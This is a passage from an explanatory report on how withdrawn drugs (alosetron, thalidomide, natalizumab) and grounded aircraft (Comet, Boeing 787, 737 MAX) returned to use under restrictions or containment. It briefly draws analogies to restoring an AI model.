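- **Dose:** 1 mg a day for the first four weeks, half the dose used in the main trials. Doctors could then double it, but had to stop the drug if four weeks on the higher dose did not help.
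- **Doctors:** enrollment in a program run by the manufacturer, and a promise to report serious side effects.
- **Patient agreement:** a form about the risks, which the patient had to read and sign before the first prescription.
- **Pharmacists:** a request to fill only prescriptions carrying the program's sticker.

These rules let doctors declare themselves qualified to diagnose IBS and manage colitis, and nobody had to check, as Public Citizen's *Allowing Lotronex Back on the Market Will Endanger Patients* (2002) pointed out. Nobody had to track patients either. FDA staff had suggested a tighter plan in which only gastroenterologists could prescribe the drug, patients and pharmacists would be registered, and there would be regular monitoring. Public Citizen also objected that no good evidence showed the lower dose worked better than a placebo.

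### Did the alosetron restrictions work?

Far fewer people took alosetron after it returned. About 275,000 had used it during its nine months on the market in 2000. Chang and colleagues report in *Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010) that 29,072 patients received it from November 2002, when sales resumed, to June 2008. This drop alone would have prevented many injuries, although some patients who might have benefited also went without the drug.

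The restrictions did little to reduce the risk of colitis in patients who took the drug. Chang and colleagues found 0.95 cases per 1,000 patient-years, about the same as before the withdrawal. This rate is far below FDA's estimates because it includes only reported cases, and many go unreported. But no patient with colitis or complications of constipation needed surgery or died. The researchers concluded that the program had made the outcomes less serious, which is plausible if patients recognized the symptoms and stopped the drug sooner.

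Two of the three researchers worked for Prometheus, the company that by then sold alosetron, and the figures have some weaknesses. Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013), in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, counted only seven cases of serious constipation from 2002 to 2011, after reviewers excluded those that did not meet the official definition. Yet the manufacturer had reported eight in little more than the first year, including one patient who had exploratory surgery. The cases from before and after the drug's return may also not be comparable, because doctors tend to report the worst cases, whereas the program actively looked for mild ones. The average case would therefore look less severe even if nothing had changed. The lack of deaths is still encouraging.

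Doctors' promises were a weak part of the program. Wolfe's second *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)* (2004) used the company's own data to show that 20% of prescribing doctors had not enrolled. Patients reported four of the first eight colitis cases, and the prescribing doctor reported none of the eight constipation cases. Most of these 16 cases were found through a voluntary survey of patients. *A patient follow-up survey programme for alosetron* (Miller, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) found that 90% of the 4,803 patients in that survey met the criteria for treatment. People who volunteer for a safety survey are probably more careful than average, but the survey was clearly better at finding problems than the doctors were.

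### How the restrictions came off

Lotronex's manufacturer soon wanted looser rules. It told FDA that low prescribing might reflect "unintended barriers" that kept suitable patients from the drug. FDA's advisers recommended keeping the risk management program unchanged until more safety data were available, as Pink Sheet's *Lotronex Risk Management Plan Should Not Be Changed* reported.

In 2007 Congress gave FDA a standard legal tool for such programs, the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). A REMS can be little more than a leaflet for patients, or it can require certified doctors, laboratory tests or a patient registry. In 2011 FDA lifted the requirement from 145 of the 222 medicines it had originally approved with a REMS, according to *Don't sell out safety*, an article defending these programs.

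Alosetron kept its restrictions for much longer. In 2016, FDA made doctors' training voluntary and dropped the prescription sticker, according to its *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information*. Most of its advisers had proposed a stricter system. BioCentury's *FDA panel votes to ease Lotronex REMS* (2013) reported that 13 of 18 wanted pharmacies' computer systems to check the doctor's certification in place of the sticker. Afterward, reports of complications did not increase, an analysis of new users from 2016 to 2020 found colitis at the expected rate, and surveyed doctors still understood the risks. FDA ended the REMS in September 2023 but kept the warnings on the label.

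The restrictions lasted 21 years. FDA removed some of them first and waited for evidence before removing the rest. It also considered that patients now had other treatments and that use was falling, so it did not expect the change to expose many more people.

### Did patients and the company capture the regulator?

Critics saw alosetron's return as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to police it. Ray Moynihan, a medical journalist, titled his 2002 BMJ article on the dispute *Alosetron: a case study in regulatory capture, or a victory for patients' rights?* A year before the return, Horton had written that FDA's drug center had become "the servant of industry".

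Horton's evidence was mostly about process. He reported that senior officials had excluded skeptical scientists from discussions of the drug and were privately negotiating its return with company executives. By his account, the company wanted to settle the terms before a public hearing and had asked who would sit on the advisory committee. He also noted that the drug center depended on industry fees. The company denied there was a back channel and called the claim "untrue and very misleading". FDA declined to discuss its internal deliberations.

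Patients had also pressed hard for the drug. Roberts (2002), in *FDA Advisory Committee for Lotronex*, told the hearing on behalf of a patients' group that the drug had dramatically improved people's lives. In the group's online survey, 96% of respondents said they would sign a consent form to get it. Norton (2002), in *Testimony to FDA April 23, 2002*, spoke for the patient foundation IFFGD, which had surveyed 350 people with IBS. Of these, 39% called their pain extreme or very severe, and a quarter had lost control of their bowels. Norton argued that leaving IBS untreated was also dangerous, because patients often had unnecessary tests and surgery.

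IFFGD took much of its funding from Glaxo, and Davis and Abraham argued that patients and industry had formed a "patient-industry complex" whose personal stories outweighed the scientific evidence. But people can be seriously ill even if they take a company's money. The bigger problem was that patients who had done well on the drug dominated the hearing, and nobody who had nearly died of colitis testified.

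A larger survey suggests that most patients were more cautious. IFFGD's *Treatment related risk, benefit, and access in functional GI and motility disorders* (2012) describes the 2007 survey, which asked 1,966 people with IBS about a drug withdrawn over a possible but unproven risk. Nearly half wanted it kept off the market until it was known whether the risk was real, and only 19% wanted it back. Even among those with severe IBS, most would not accept a 1 in 100 chance of death for complete relief, though 15% would. A restricted return makes sense for such a group because it gives the drug to the minority who want it without exposing everyone else.

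The critics' main prediction was wrong. Wolfe told the 2002 hearing that bringing the drug back was "likely, if not certain" to end in another ban, and Stolley expected more deaths. The drug is still on sale, and the follow-up studies recorded no deaths from either complication. This doesn't refute the charge of capture, since a compromised process can still reach a tolerable result. The outcome may also owe much to doctors' reluctance to prescribe the drug. Lewis, in a review written with help paid for by Prometheus, suggested that safety worries and fear of lawsuits had discouraged them.

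### Thalidomide and the STEPS program

A West German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956, and it went on sale in 46 other countries. In late 1961, doctors linked it to severe limb defects in babies. By the time most countries had withdrawn it, around 10,000 affected children had been born, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. In 1965, a doctor reported that the drug worked well against erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy.

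FDA approved thalidomide for this complication on July 16, 1998. It was a first approval in the US, since FDA (1998) had never allowed the drug on the market before, but in practice it faced the same problem as a return. Everyone knew exactly what the drug could do, and a single dose at the wrong time in pregnancy could be enough to do it. The manufacturer, Celgene, therefore built a control system called STEPS, the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety. It worked as follows:

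1. Doctors, pharmacists and patients all registered. An unregistered doctor could not prescribe the drug.
2. The doctor explained the risks to the patient, both in person and in writing.
3. Women who could become pregnant took a pregnancy test before starting, and sexually active women used two methods of contraception before, during and after treatment.
4. They repeated the test every week for the first four weeks and every four weeks after that.
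5. Men used condoms, even after a vasectomy, because semen might carry the drug.
6. Patients received at most four weeks' supply at a time, with no automatic refills.
7. Patients filled in regular surveys. If a woman became pregnant, she stopped the drug at once, and FDA and Celgene received a report.

The limited supply made the other rules enforceable, because a woman who skipped her test would soon run out of pills. Alosetron patients, by contrast, signed their agreement once. The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* also surveyed patients as an outside check on STEPS.

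About 124,000 patients registered for thalidomide between September 1998 and the end of 2004, 43% of them female. *Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) recorded one pregnancy during treatment, which ended in a miscarriage. Two other women were found to be pregnant before they received the drug. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid* reported two more pregnancies among the partners of male patients in the first year. Those men had stopped treatment 35 and 65 days before conception, so both had followed the rule to use contraception for one month after treatment.

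This record is impressive, but thalidomide's patients made it easier to achieve. Doctors also prescribed the drug for cancers such as multiple myeloma, which mostly affects older people, so many of the women were probably past childbearing age. Patients who take isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects, tend to be much younger. Isotretinoin has a similar US program, iPLEDGE, and *Ethical challenges pregnancy prevention programs* reports that pregnancies continued during the program's first full year. The same kind of control may therefore work less well when more users are at risk.

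### The same drug in Brazil

Brazil brought thalidomide back without tight controls. It suspended sales in 1962 and approved the drug for leprosy complications three years later. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that detailed rules came much later. Decrees in 1997 and 1998 regulated prescription and dispensing, a 2003 law made official supervision mandatory, and the current rules date from 2011.

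Affected children continued to be born in the meantime. In 1996, Castilla and colleagues described 34 cases among South American children born after 1965, mostly in parts of Brazil where leprosy was common. Schuler-Faccini and colleagues reported three more Brazilian cases in 2007, after the new law had passed. These counts include only the cases researchers found, so the true number may be higher.

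The comparison with the US is imperfect because Brazil has far more leprosy, and therefore more young women who might take the drug or live with someone who does. Some affected mothers had taken pills meant for another person, which is harder to prevent where a medicine is widely available and many patients have little contact with doctors. Still, outcomes differed greatly even though the drug was the same and its harm was well known in both countries. It is therefore hard to judge whether thalidomide is "safe enough" without also asking who controls it and how well, since written conditions would not have helped much in a clinic that could not carry them out.

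### Natalizumab: a test that sorted patients by risk

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004, and in a large trial it cut relapses by about two thirds. On February 28, 2005, its makers, Biogen and Elan, suspended sales because two patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. A third case emerged soon afterward.

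The companies set out to check whether any other patients had the infection without knowing it, and how many. Yousry and colleagues (2006) reviewed more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found no confirmed cases beyond those three. They put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment. In February 2006 FDA let former trial patients resume the drug. In March its advisers unanimously supported a wider return, which the agency approved on June 5.

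Natalizumab came back under a program called TOUCH. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to enroll. Patients received the drug by drip about once a month, and before each infusion a nurse went through a checklist of new symptoms and other medicines. Doctors examined patients three and six months after the first dose, then every six months. They generally gave the drug alone, because the first two patients with PML had been taking it with another drug that affects the immune system.

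TOUCH did not stop PML. By the end of February 2012, Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients worldwide, about twice the rate estimated before the drug's return. The rate was higher mainly because the risk rises with longer treatment, and almost nobody had taken the drug for more than two years when FDA made its decision. Doctors could use the checklist to help spot the infection early, but not to predict which patients were likely to get it.

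Scientists developed a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML but lives harmlessly in more than half of adults. The antibodies show that someone has been infected. When the scientists tested blood that 54 patients had given before developing PML, all 54 were positive. The FDA added the test result to the drug's label in January 2012.

Doctors could now combine the test with two other risk factors: previous use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and more than two years on natalizumab. Bloomgren and colleagues estimated the risk at 0.09 per 1,000 or less for patients without antibodies. For patients with antibodies and both other risk factors, it was about 11 per 1,000, more than a hundred times higher. The test misses a few infections, and a patient can catch the virus later, so doctors have to repeat it.

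The test also seems to have prevented cases, although the evidence is less direct. Vukusic and colleagues (2020) found that among French patients the rate of PML rose every year until 2013, then fell by about 23% a year as doctors took more account of individual risk. Nobody found a reliable way to predict which patients would develop colitis on alosetron, so its program could only limit the drug to people with the most to gain and tell them what to watch for.

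### Rofecoxib never came back

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in September 2004, after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in long-term users. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that it could return. The New York Times soon reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to makers of such drugs. Without those ten, the panel would have voted 14 to 8 against its return.

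Merck never brought rofecoxib back. The company faced thousands of lawsuits, and patients could choose from many other painkillers, including the similar drug celecoxib. Rofecoxib may have been the only drug that helped some patients, but they were never as easy to identify as people with leprosy complications or aggressive multiple sclerosis. A favorable vote from experts was not enough without a clear group of patients and a company willing to accept the cost.

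### Which restrictions are known to have reduced harm?

All three drugs were for people with a serious illness who had few good alternatives. Each program required doctors to enroll and patients to acknowledge the risk, and researchers kept collecting data afterward. The manufacturer ran each program, although it profited from wider use. The FDA accepted that some people would still be hurt.

FDA staff had a stricter idea of when to use such a program. By Wolfe's account, they met internally in April 2002 and listed the features of an ideal drug for restricted approval. It should treat a life-threatening, uncommon and well-defined disease, with a clear benefit that no other treatment matched. Its danger should be well understood and reducible. Wolfe said that alosetron met none of these criteria, which was a little harsh given how well its patients later did. Thalidomide and natalizumab fit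 the list much better. Their dangers had known causes that doctors could test for.

The evidence is strongest for checks that target the cause of the harm and are repeated during treatment. Pregnancy tests, contraception and short prescriptions nearly eliminated pregnancies exposed to thalidomide in the US, though nobody has worked out how much each measure contributed. Natalizumab's antibody test has the clearest effect of any single measure. Limiting alosetron to a small group surely reduced the number of injuries, and warning patients about early symptoms probably made the remaining injuries less severe.

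The evidence is weakest for enrollment and training when nobody checks compliance. A fifth of alosetron's prescribers ignored the enrollment rule early on, and complications did not rise after the FDA made training voluntary in 2016. Training may have mattered more in 2002, when doctors were less familiar with the risks. Restrictions on a restored AI model could be similarly weak if customers only had to sign a promise to use it responsibly and nobody checked how they used it.

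## What had to be shown before grounded aircraft flew again?

Airlines can't choose their passengers the way doctors could choose which patients should take natalizumab, and passengers have no practical way to judge whether a repair has worked. The decision to fly a grounded type of aircraft again therefore depends mainly on the aircraft itself. Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually want to know the root cause first. In two well-known cases, the authorities let aircraft return without knowing it. One of those returns was followed by another crash within weeks, and the other has worked fairly well.

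### The Comet returned with many changes and no known cause

The British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the air in its cabin pressed unusually hard on the walls. On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), immediately suspended its Comet services.

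A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness standards, looked for anything that might have caused the crash. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), it considered six main possibilities:

- vibration of the control surfaces
- structural failure, for example in a strong gust
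- faulty flying controls
- metal fatigue (cracking under repeated loads), mainly in the wing
- a sudden loss of cabin pressure, perhaps through a defective window
- an engine fire, which it thought most likely.

Engineers modified the aircraft to deal with these dangers. They added protection against a broken turbine blade, although no Comet engine had ever had one. But they did nothing about fatigue in the cabin walls, because de Havilland had already tested a section of cabin by pressurizing it 18,000 times. The section cracked at the corner of a window, but only after far more cycles than any Comet in service had been through.

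Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, told the government that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory body, the Air Safety Board, acknowledged that nobody had found the cause. It could not rule out that the same fault had destroyed another Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953. It still saw "no justification for imposing special restrictions", such as a limit on altitude or on the number of flights per aircraft.

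Passenger flights resumed on March 23, 1954. Sixteen days later, a second Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

### What the Comet investigation found

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a complete Comet cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Engineers used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin split open from the corner of a window.

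The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 flights and the Naples one 900, but this didn't contradict the result. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation noted that, under such high stress, the lives of structures built to the same drawings could vary by a factor of at least nine. Wreckage from Elba confirmed that fatigue had broken the cabin. In Parliament, the minister was more cautious about Naples, because the court could not give a definite answer given the lack of wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

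De Havilland's earlier fatigue test had been misleading. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the company had already pumped the test section of the cabin to twice its normal working pressure, which made the metal around the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The section then lasted about six times as long as the complete aircraft tested in the tank. No aircraft in service had been accidentally strengthened in this way. In 1956, Britain began requiring manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

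De Havilland had exceeded the official strength requirements, and engineers in 1954 knew little about fatigue in pressurized cabins, so it would be unfair to call the return to service reckless by the standards of the time. But the authorities could have waited for more evidence. When flights resumed, the front of the cabin from the Elba crash was still on the seabed. It reached the laboratory on April 15, a week after the second crash, and the navy eventually recovered far more wreckage than officials had expected in March.

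Waiting might not have been enough, though. The investigators turned to cabin fatigue chiefly because the second crash was so similar to the first, and because it happened after modifications that seemed to rule out many other explanations. Comets did not carry airline passengers again until a new version, the Comet 4, entered service four years later.

### The 787 came back with a steel box around its battery

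The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries, each made of eight cells. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. On January 7, 2013, the auxiliary battery caught fire in a parked Japan Airlines 787 in Boston. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The Japan Transport Safety Board recorded four minor injuries among the 137 people on board, all during the evacuation. The FAA grounded US 787s the same day, and regulators in other countries soon grounded theirs.

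In both cases, a short circuit inside one cell probably set off thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can cool. The heat then spread to the other cells. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the Boston case, Boeing had expected a cell to release gas or liquid about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice before the 787s in service had flown 52,000 hours in total. That is nearly 400 times the predicted rate, although two failures are too few to measure the actual rate precisely.

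Boeing did not know what had caused the short circuits, so it redesigned the system in three layers:

1. To make a cell less likely to fail, it reduced the battery's voltage range, improved drainage and tightened the manufacturing tests.
2. To stop one failing cell from overheating the next, it added insulation between the cells and vents in the battery case.
3. To protect the aircraft if several cells failed anyway, it put the battery in a sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas outside.

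The FAA approved Boeing's test plan on March 12, and its specialists watched the tests. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reported that Boeing had spent more than 100,000 hours preparing, running, and analyzing the tests. In one test, Boeing ignited propane inside the enclosure, whose walls bulged but held. The last test was a flight of one hour and 49 minutes on April 5, with 11 people on board, including two FAA representatives, according to Boeing (2013). The flight could show that the new system worked normally, but the deliberate failures on the ground were better evidence that it could contain a fire.

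On April 19, the FAA approved the changes. Its formal order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required airlines to install the new batteries, chargers, enclosures and ducts. The first modified 787s flew in late April, a little over three months after the grounding. The NTSB never determined the precise cause of the short circuit, because the heat had destroyed too much of the evidence.

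### How investigators judged the 787's batteries

Most of the NTSB's criticism concerned the original approval. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make only one cell vent, without a fire. It relied heavily on a single 2006 test in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through a cell. The neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent.

The conditions in that test were too easy. GS Yuasa used an early version of the battery, without the electrical grounding it would have on an aircraft. It also ran the test at an ordinary operating temperature, well below the battery's maximum of 158°F. When the NTSB repeated the test at the maximum temperature, the failure spread to every cell. The prediction of one failure in 10 million hours was also weak. It was based on about 14,000 similar industrial cells that had never failed, but the NTSB found no documented analysis of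 whether aircraft conditions would be harder on the cells.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) argued that outside experts could have caught the mistake. By 2000, researchers on a US government program for car batteries had already shown that a short circuit in one cell could spread to others. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA bring in independent specialists early when it approves new technology.

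In March 2014, a joint review by the FAA and Boeing found that the 787 "was soundly designed". Eight months later, the NTSB blamed the fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and on the FAA's failure to notice this. The joint review covered the whole aircraft rather than just the battery, which may explain part of the difference, but the FAA and Boeing were also reviewing their own work.

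The NTSB was more positive about the tests for returning the aircraft to service. It wrote that Boeing's description of them was consistent with its own recommendations, which called for forcing a cell into thermal runaway with the battery installed as on the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. This is meaningful support for the repair, although the NTSB was relying on Boeing's account of the tests.

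Other findings suggest that the first layer of protection was still weak. NTSB investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory after it had started making the redesigned battery. They found that workers could crease the electrodes while flattening them, and that welding could leave stray metal particles. Both defects can lead to short circuits, and the factory's scans could not reliably detect them. Demand for the new batteries was so high that production staff were working 12-hour shifts.

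### The redesigned battery failed too

On January 14, 2014, a maintenance technician saw white smoke coming from a parked Japan Airlines 787 at Narita Airport near Tokyo. A cell in its redesigned main battery had overheated. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) found slight heat damage in the next cell, which still worked, and none outside the enclosure. The battery could still have supplied enough voltage to continue a flight. Both failures in 2013 had damaged all eight cells.

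Investigators took the battery apart and examined samples for months, but again could not establish why the cell had overheated. The bureau concluded that the second and third layers had worked but still urged Boeing to develop further improvements. The enclosure had contained the failure of only one cell, so the incident did not show whether it could contain a failure of all eight. In November 2017, another main battery overheated on a United Airlines 787 approaching Paris, and the aircraft landed safely.

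The journalist Christine Negroni quoted Norihiro Goto, who led the Japan Transport Safety Board, as saying, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution". Negroni was skeptical, and passengers could reasonably have felt uneasy too. But the later failures support Goto's view more than they undermine it, because cells continued to fail but the failures became much less dangerous.

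The solution protected only against fires in those two batteries. In July 2013, less than three months after the 787's return, a fire broke out near the tail of an empty Ethiopian Airlines 787 at London's Heathrow Airport. It started in an emergency locator transmitter, a radio beacon that helps rescuers find a crashed aircraft. The beacon had its own small lithium battery, which was outside the steel enclosures. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), an order issued that month, required airlines to remove or inspect the device.

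### The FAA expected more 737 MAX crashes if nothing changed

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Suspicion soon fell on MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle more like earlier 737s, but had not described it in the pilots' manuals.

The FAA did not ground the aircraft. On November 7, it ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure while Boeing worked on a software change. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, a fleet that would eventually number about 4,800 aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its 45-year life, or roughly one every three years. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly.

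The FAA evidently judged that, with the reminder, pilots could contain the known fault well enough to keep the risk acceptable for the months it would take to change the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and most other countries followed before the FAA grounded it on March 13. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, when a committee of the House of Representatives released it.

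### How the 737 MAX returned

Investigators established how the crashes happened before the aircraft returned to service. The MCAS software took readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading made the software respond as if the nose were dangerously high, so it pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it.

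Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct such a fault. In September 2019, the NTSB criticized the simulator tests behind this assumption because they had not reproduced the confusing alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. Like the earlier tests of the Comet's cabin and the 787's battery, they had been easier than real service.

The repair began with the software, which now compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls. The sensor comparison addresses the cause of the crashes, and the other two changes limit the damage if MCAS still activates wrongly.

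The investigation also revealed faults that had not caused either crash. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a computer fault could move the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose. Boeing then had the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other. A later review found that some wires controlling the same surface ran too close together, so a short circuit might move it. The FAA required airlines to separate the wires. Changing only MCAS and returning the aircraft to service quickly would have left both problems in place.

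The next requirement was pilot training. Boeing had marketed the MAX partly by promising that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training. It reversed its position in January 2020, and the FAA made simulator training mandatory. That September, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tested the proposed training with airline pilots of varying experience.

The FAA flew its own certification flights that summer, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft on September 30. The agency lifted the grounding order on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Before carrying passengers, each aircraft still needed the new software and wiring, a sensor test and a readiness flight without passengers. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each newly built MAX.

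### Pressure, outside reviews and a second regulator

The grounding was very expensive for Boeing, which repeatedly predicted an early return. In November 2019, the company said it might resume deliveries the following month. Dickson met Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, on December 12. The FAA then told Congress that Boeing was pursuing a schedule that was "not realistic", and that its public statements could appear designed to rush the agency. Boeing dismissed Muilenburg later that month. Dickson had already told FAA staff to take as much time as they needed.

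The evidence for the return still attracted criticism. In December 2020, a Senate committee reported that Boeing staff had improperly coached test pilots during a 2019 simulator exercise on how quickly crews would react to an MCAS failure. This was troubling because the original mistake had partly been to overestimate how quickly crews would react. The FAA defended its review as thorough, but it withheld many technical documents as Boeing's trade secrets, so outside engineers could not fully check the repair.

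Some outsiders did have access. A group from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the original approval and found that Boeing had not given regulators a full enough picture of MCAS. A separate board of specialists from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a government transport laboratory examined the repair. None of its members had worked on the original approval. The second review was probably more useful for deciding whether the aircraft should return, because engineers can make a new mistake in a repair even when they understand the original one.

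The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set four conditions of its own in April 2019. It wanted to approve the design changes itself instead of accepting the FAA's judgment, complete a broader review of the design, be satisfied that investigators understood both crashes, and confirm that crews were properly trained. It made its own test flights in September 2020 and approved the aircraft on January 27, 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

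EASA reached nearly the same answer as the FAA, but it let pilots switch off a distracting false warning, which the FAA did not allow, and temporarily banned the MAX from one type of high-precision landing approach. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source of data on the angle of the wing. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, although politics may have contributed to the delay.

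In the five years after the FAA lifted its order, no 737 MAX crashed because of MCAS, but the aircraft had other problems. In April 2021, airlines stopped flying about 100 of the planes because a manufacturing change had left some equipment with poor electrical grounding. Less than three years later, the type was grounded again for a different reason.

### When the fault may be in individual aircraft

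On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day, and on January 24 it approved a procedure for returning them to service one at a time. Airlines had to inspect each door plug and its bolts and fittings, correct any damage and tighten the fasteners. Flights resumed on January 26.

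At that point, the NTSB had not yet reported that four bolts were missing from the plug when the aircraft left the factory. The FAA could act anyway because a mechanic could see whether each aircraft had the right parts in the right places. How the bolts had gone missing mattered more for aircraft Boeing had yet to build, so the FAA also stopped the company from increasing MAX production while it examined the factory's quality control.

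Inspection works less well for a hidden crack that grows. On November 4, 2025, the left engine and the structure attaching it to the wing broke off a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people. On November 8, the FAA grounded the type until operators had inspected and repaired each aircraft by an approved method. Investigators found fatigue cracks in the part that held the engine structure to the wing.

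Inspectors following the existing schedule would not have found them in time, because the aircraft was about 7,000 flights short of its next detailed check of that part. Boeing told operators in 2011 about earlier failures of a bearing there, but did not consider them a danger to flight. Any return therefore needed a new inspection method and a new schedule. UPS announced in January 2026 that it had retired its whole MD-11 fleet. FedEx, the other large US operator, had said in December that it expected its MD-11s to return by the end of May 2026.

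### When is containment good enough?

The Comet and the 787 both flew again although engineers did not know what had caused their failures. On the Comet, they had addressed possible causes one at a time, and each change helped only if the guess behind it was right. The 787's steel enclosure was a form of containment, which limits the damage if a fault recurs. The heat and gas would end up in the enclosure whatever had made the cell fail, so it did not depend on a correct guess.

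Containing a failure can substitute for knowing its cause only when engineers can say how bad the failure could get and where the damage would occur. A battery holds a limited amount of energy and stays in one place. The FAA also regarded the 787's batteries as redundant, so the aircraft could keep flying without one. The Comet's failure had no such limit, because once a crack began to spread rapidly, the whole cabin burst.

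Engineers can sometimes create a limit on damage where none existed. According to the FAA, Boeing and other manufacturers of the period designed cabins with extra paths to carry the load and features to stop or turn a crack. Such a cabin could survive damage that would have destroyed a Comet. This protection is hard to add to a finished aircraft, which is a good reason to plan for containment before anything goes wrong.

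The barrier also has to withstand the worst case, which can be hard to identify. In 2014, the NTSB triggered thermal runaway in single 787 battery cells by pressing on the cell, driving in a nail or heating it with a pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C, depending on the method. A manufacturer that tried only the mildest method could honestly report that its barrier had passed, even though the barrier might not contain a real failure.

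Even a strong barrier does not make the cause irrelevant, since the remaining risk also depends on how often the barrier is needed:

*rate of disasters = rate of failures × chance that the barrier fails*

The aviation standard requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Before the redesign, the 787's batteries failed about once in 26,000 hours. If that rate had continued and every uncontained failure were catastrophic, the enclosure would have had to contain all but about one in 39,000 failures to meet the standard. Treating every uncontained failure as catastrophic is pessimistic, since neither failure in 2013 destroyed an aircraft. But no company could burn enough batteries to demonstrate that reliability directly. Boeing also needed to make cell failures rarer, and the Japanese regulator was right to keep asking for improvements after Narita.

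The 737 MAX had the most convincing repair of these cases because Boeing corrected the known cause and also limited what MCAS could do if it went wrong again. That took 20 months, compared with about three for the 787. A tested barrier can therefore justify an earlier return if it limits the damage from a failure and the search for the cause continues. An AI model with network access may be much harder to contain than a battery, because it can do damage far from the computer it runs on.

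## How far may an emergency lower the standard of proof?

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months partly because airlines had other aircraft to fly. In an emergency, people can die because regulators wait for better evidence. US law has a written test for this situation. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA) for an unapproved medical product, or for a new use of an approved one, during a declared emergency.

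During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine on weak evidence, revoked the authorization and then refused to reinstate it. A pair of antibodies and a vaccine returned to use after a pause. The gene therapy Elevidys had ordinary approval rather than an emergency authorization, but in 2025 it returned faster than the antibodies or the vaccine had.

### What the emergency test requires

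FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out five requirements:

1. The secretary of health and human services declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The emergency may be actual or potential.
2. The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
3. Given all the available scientific evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective".
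4. The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
5. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

For ordinary approval, the law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, normally from well-controlled clinical trials (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). Under the emergency test, the FDA must consider such trials if there are any, but it can also rely on animal studies and laboratory work.

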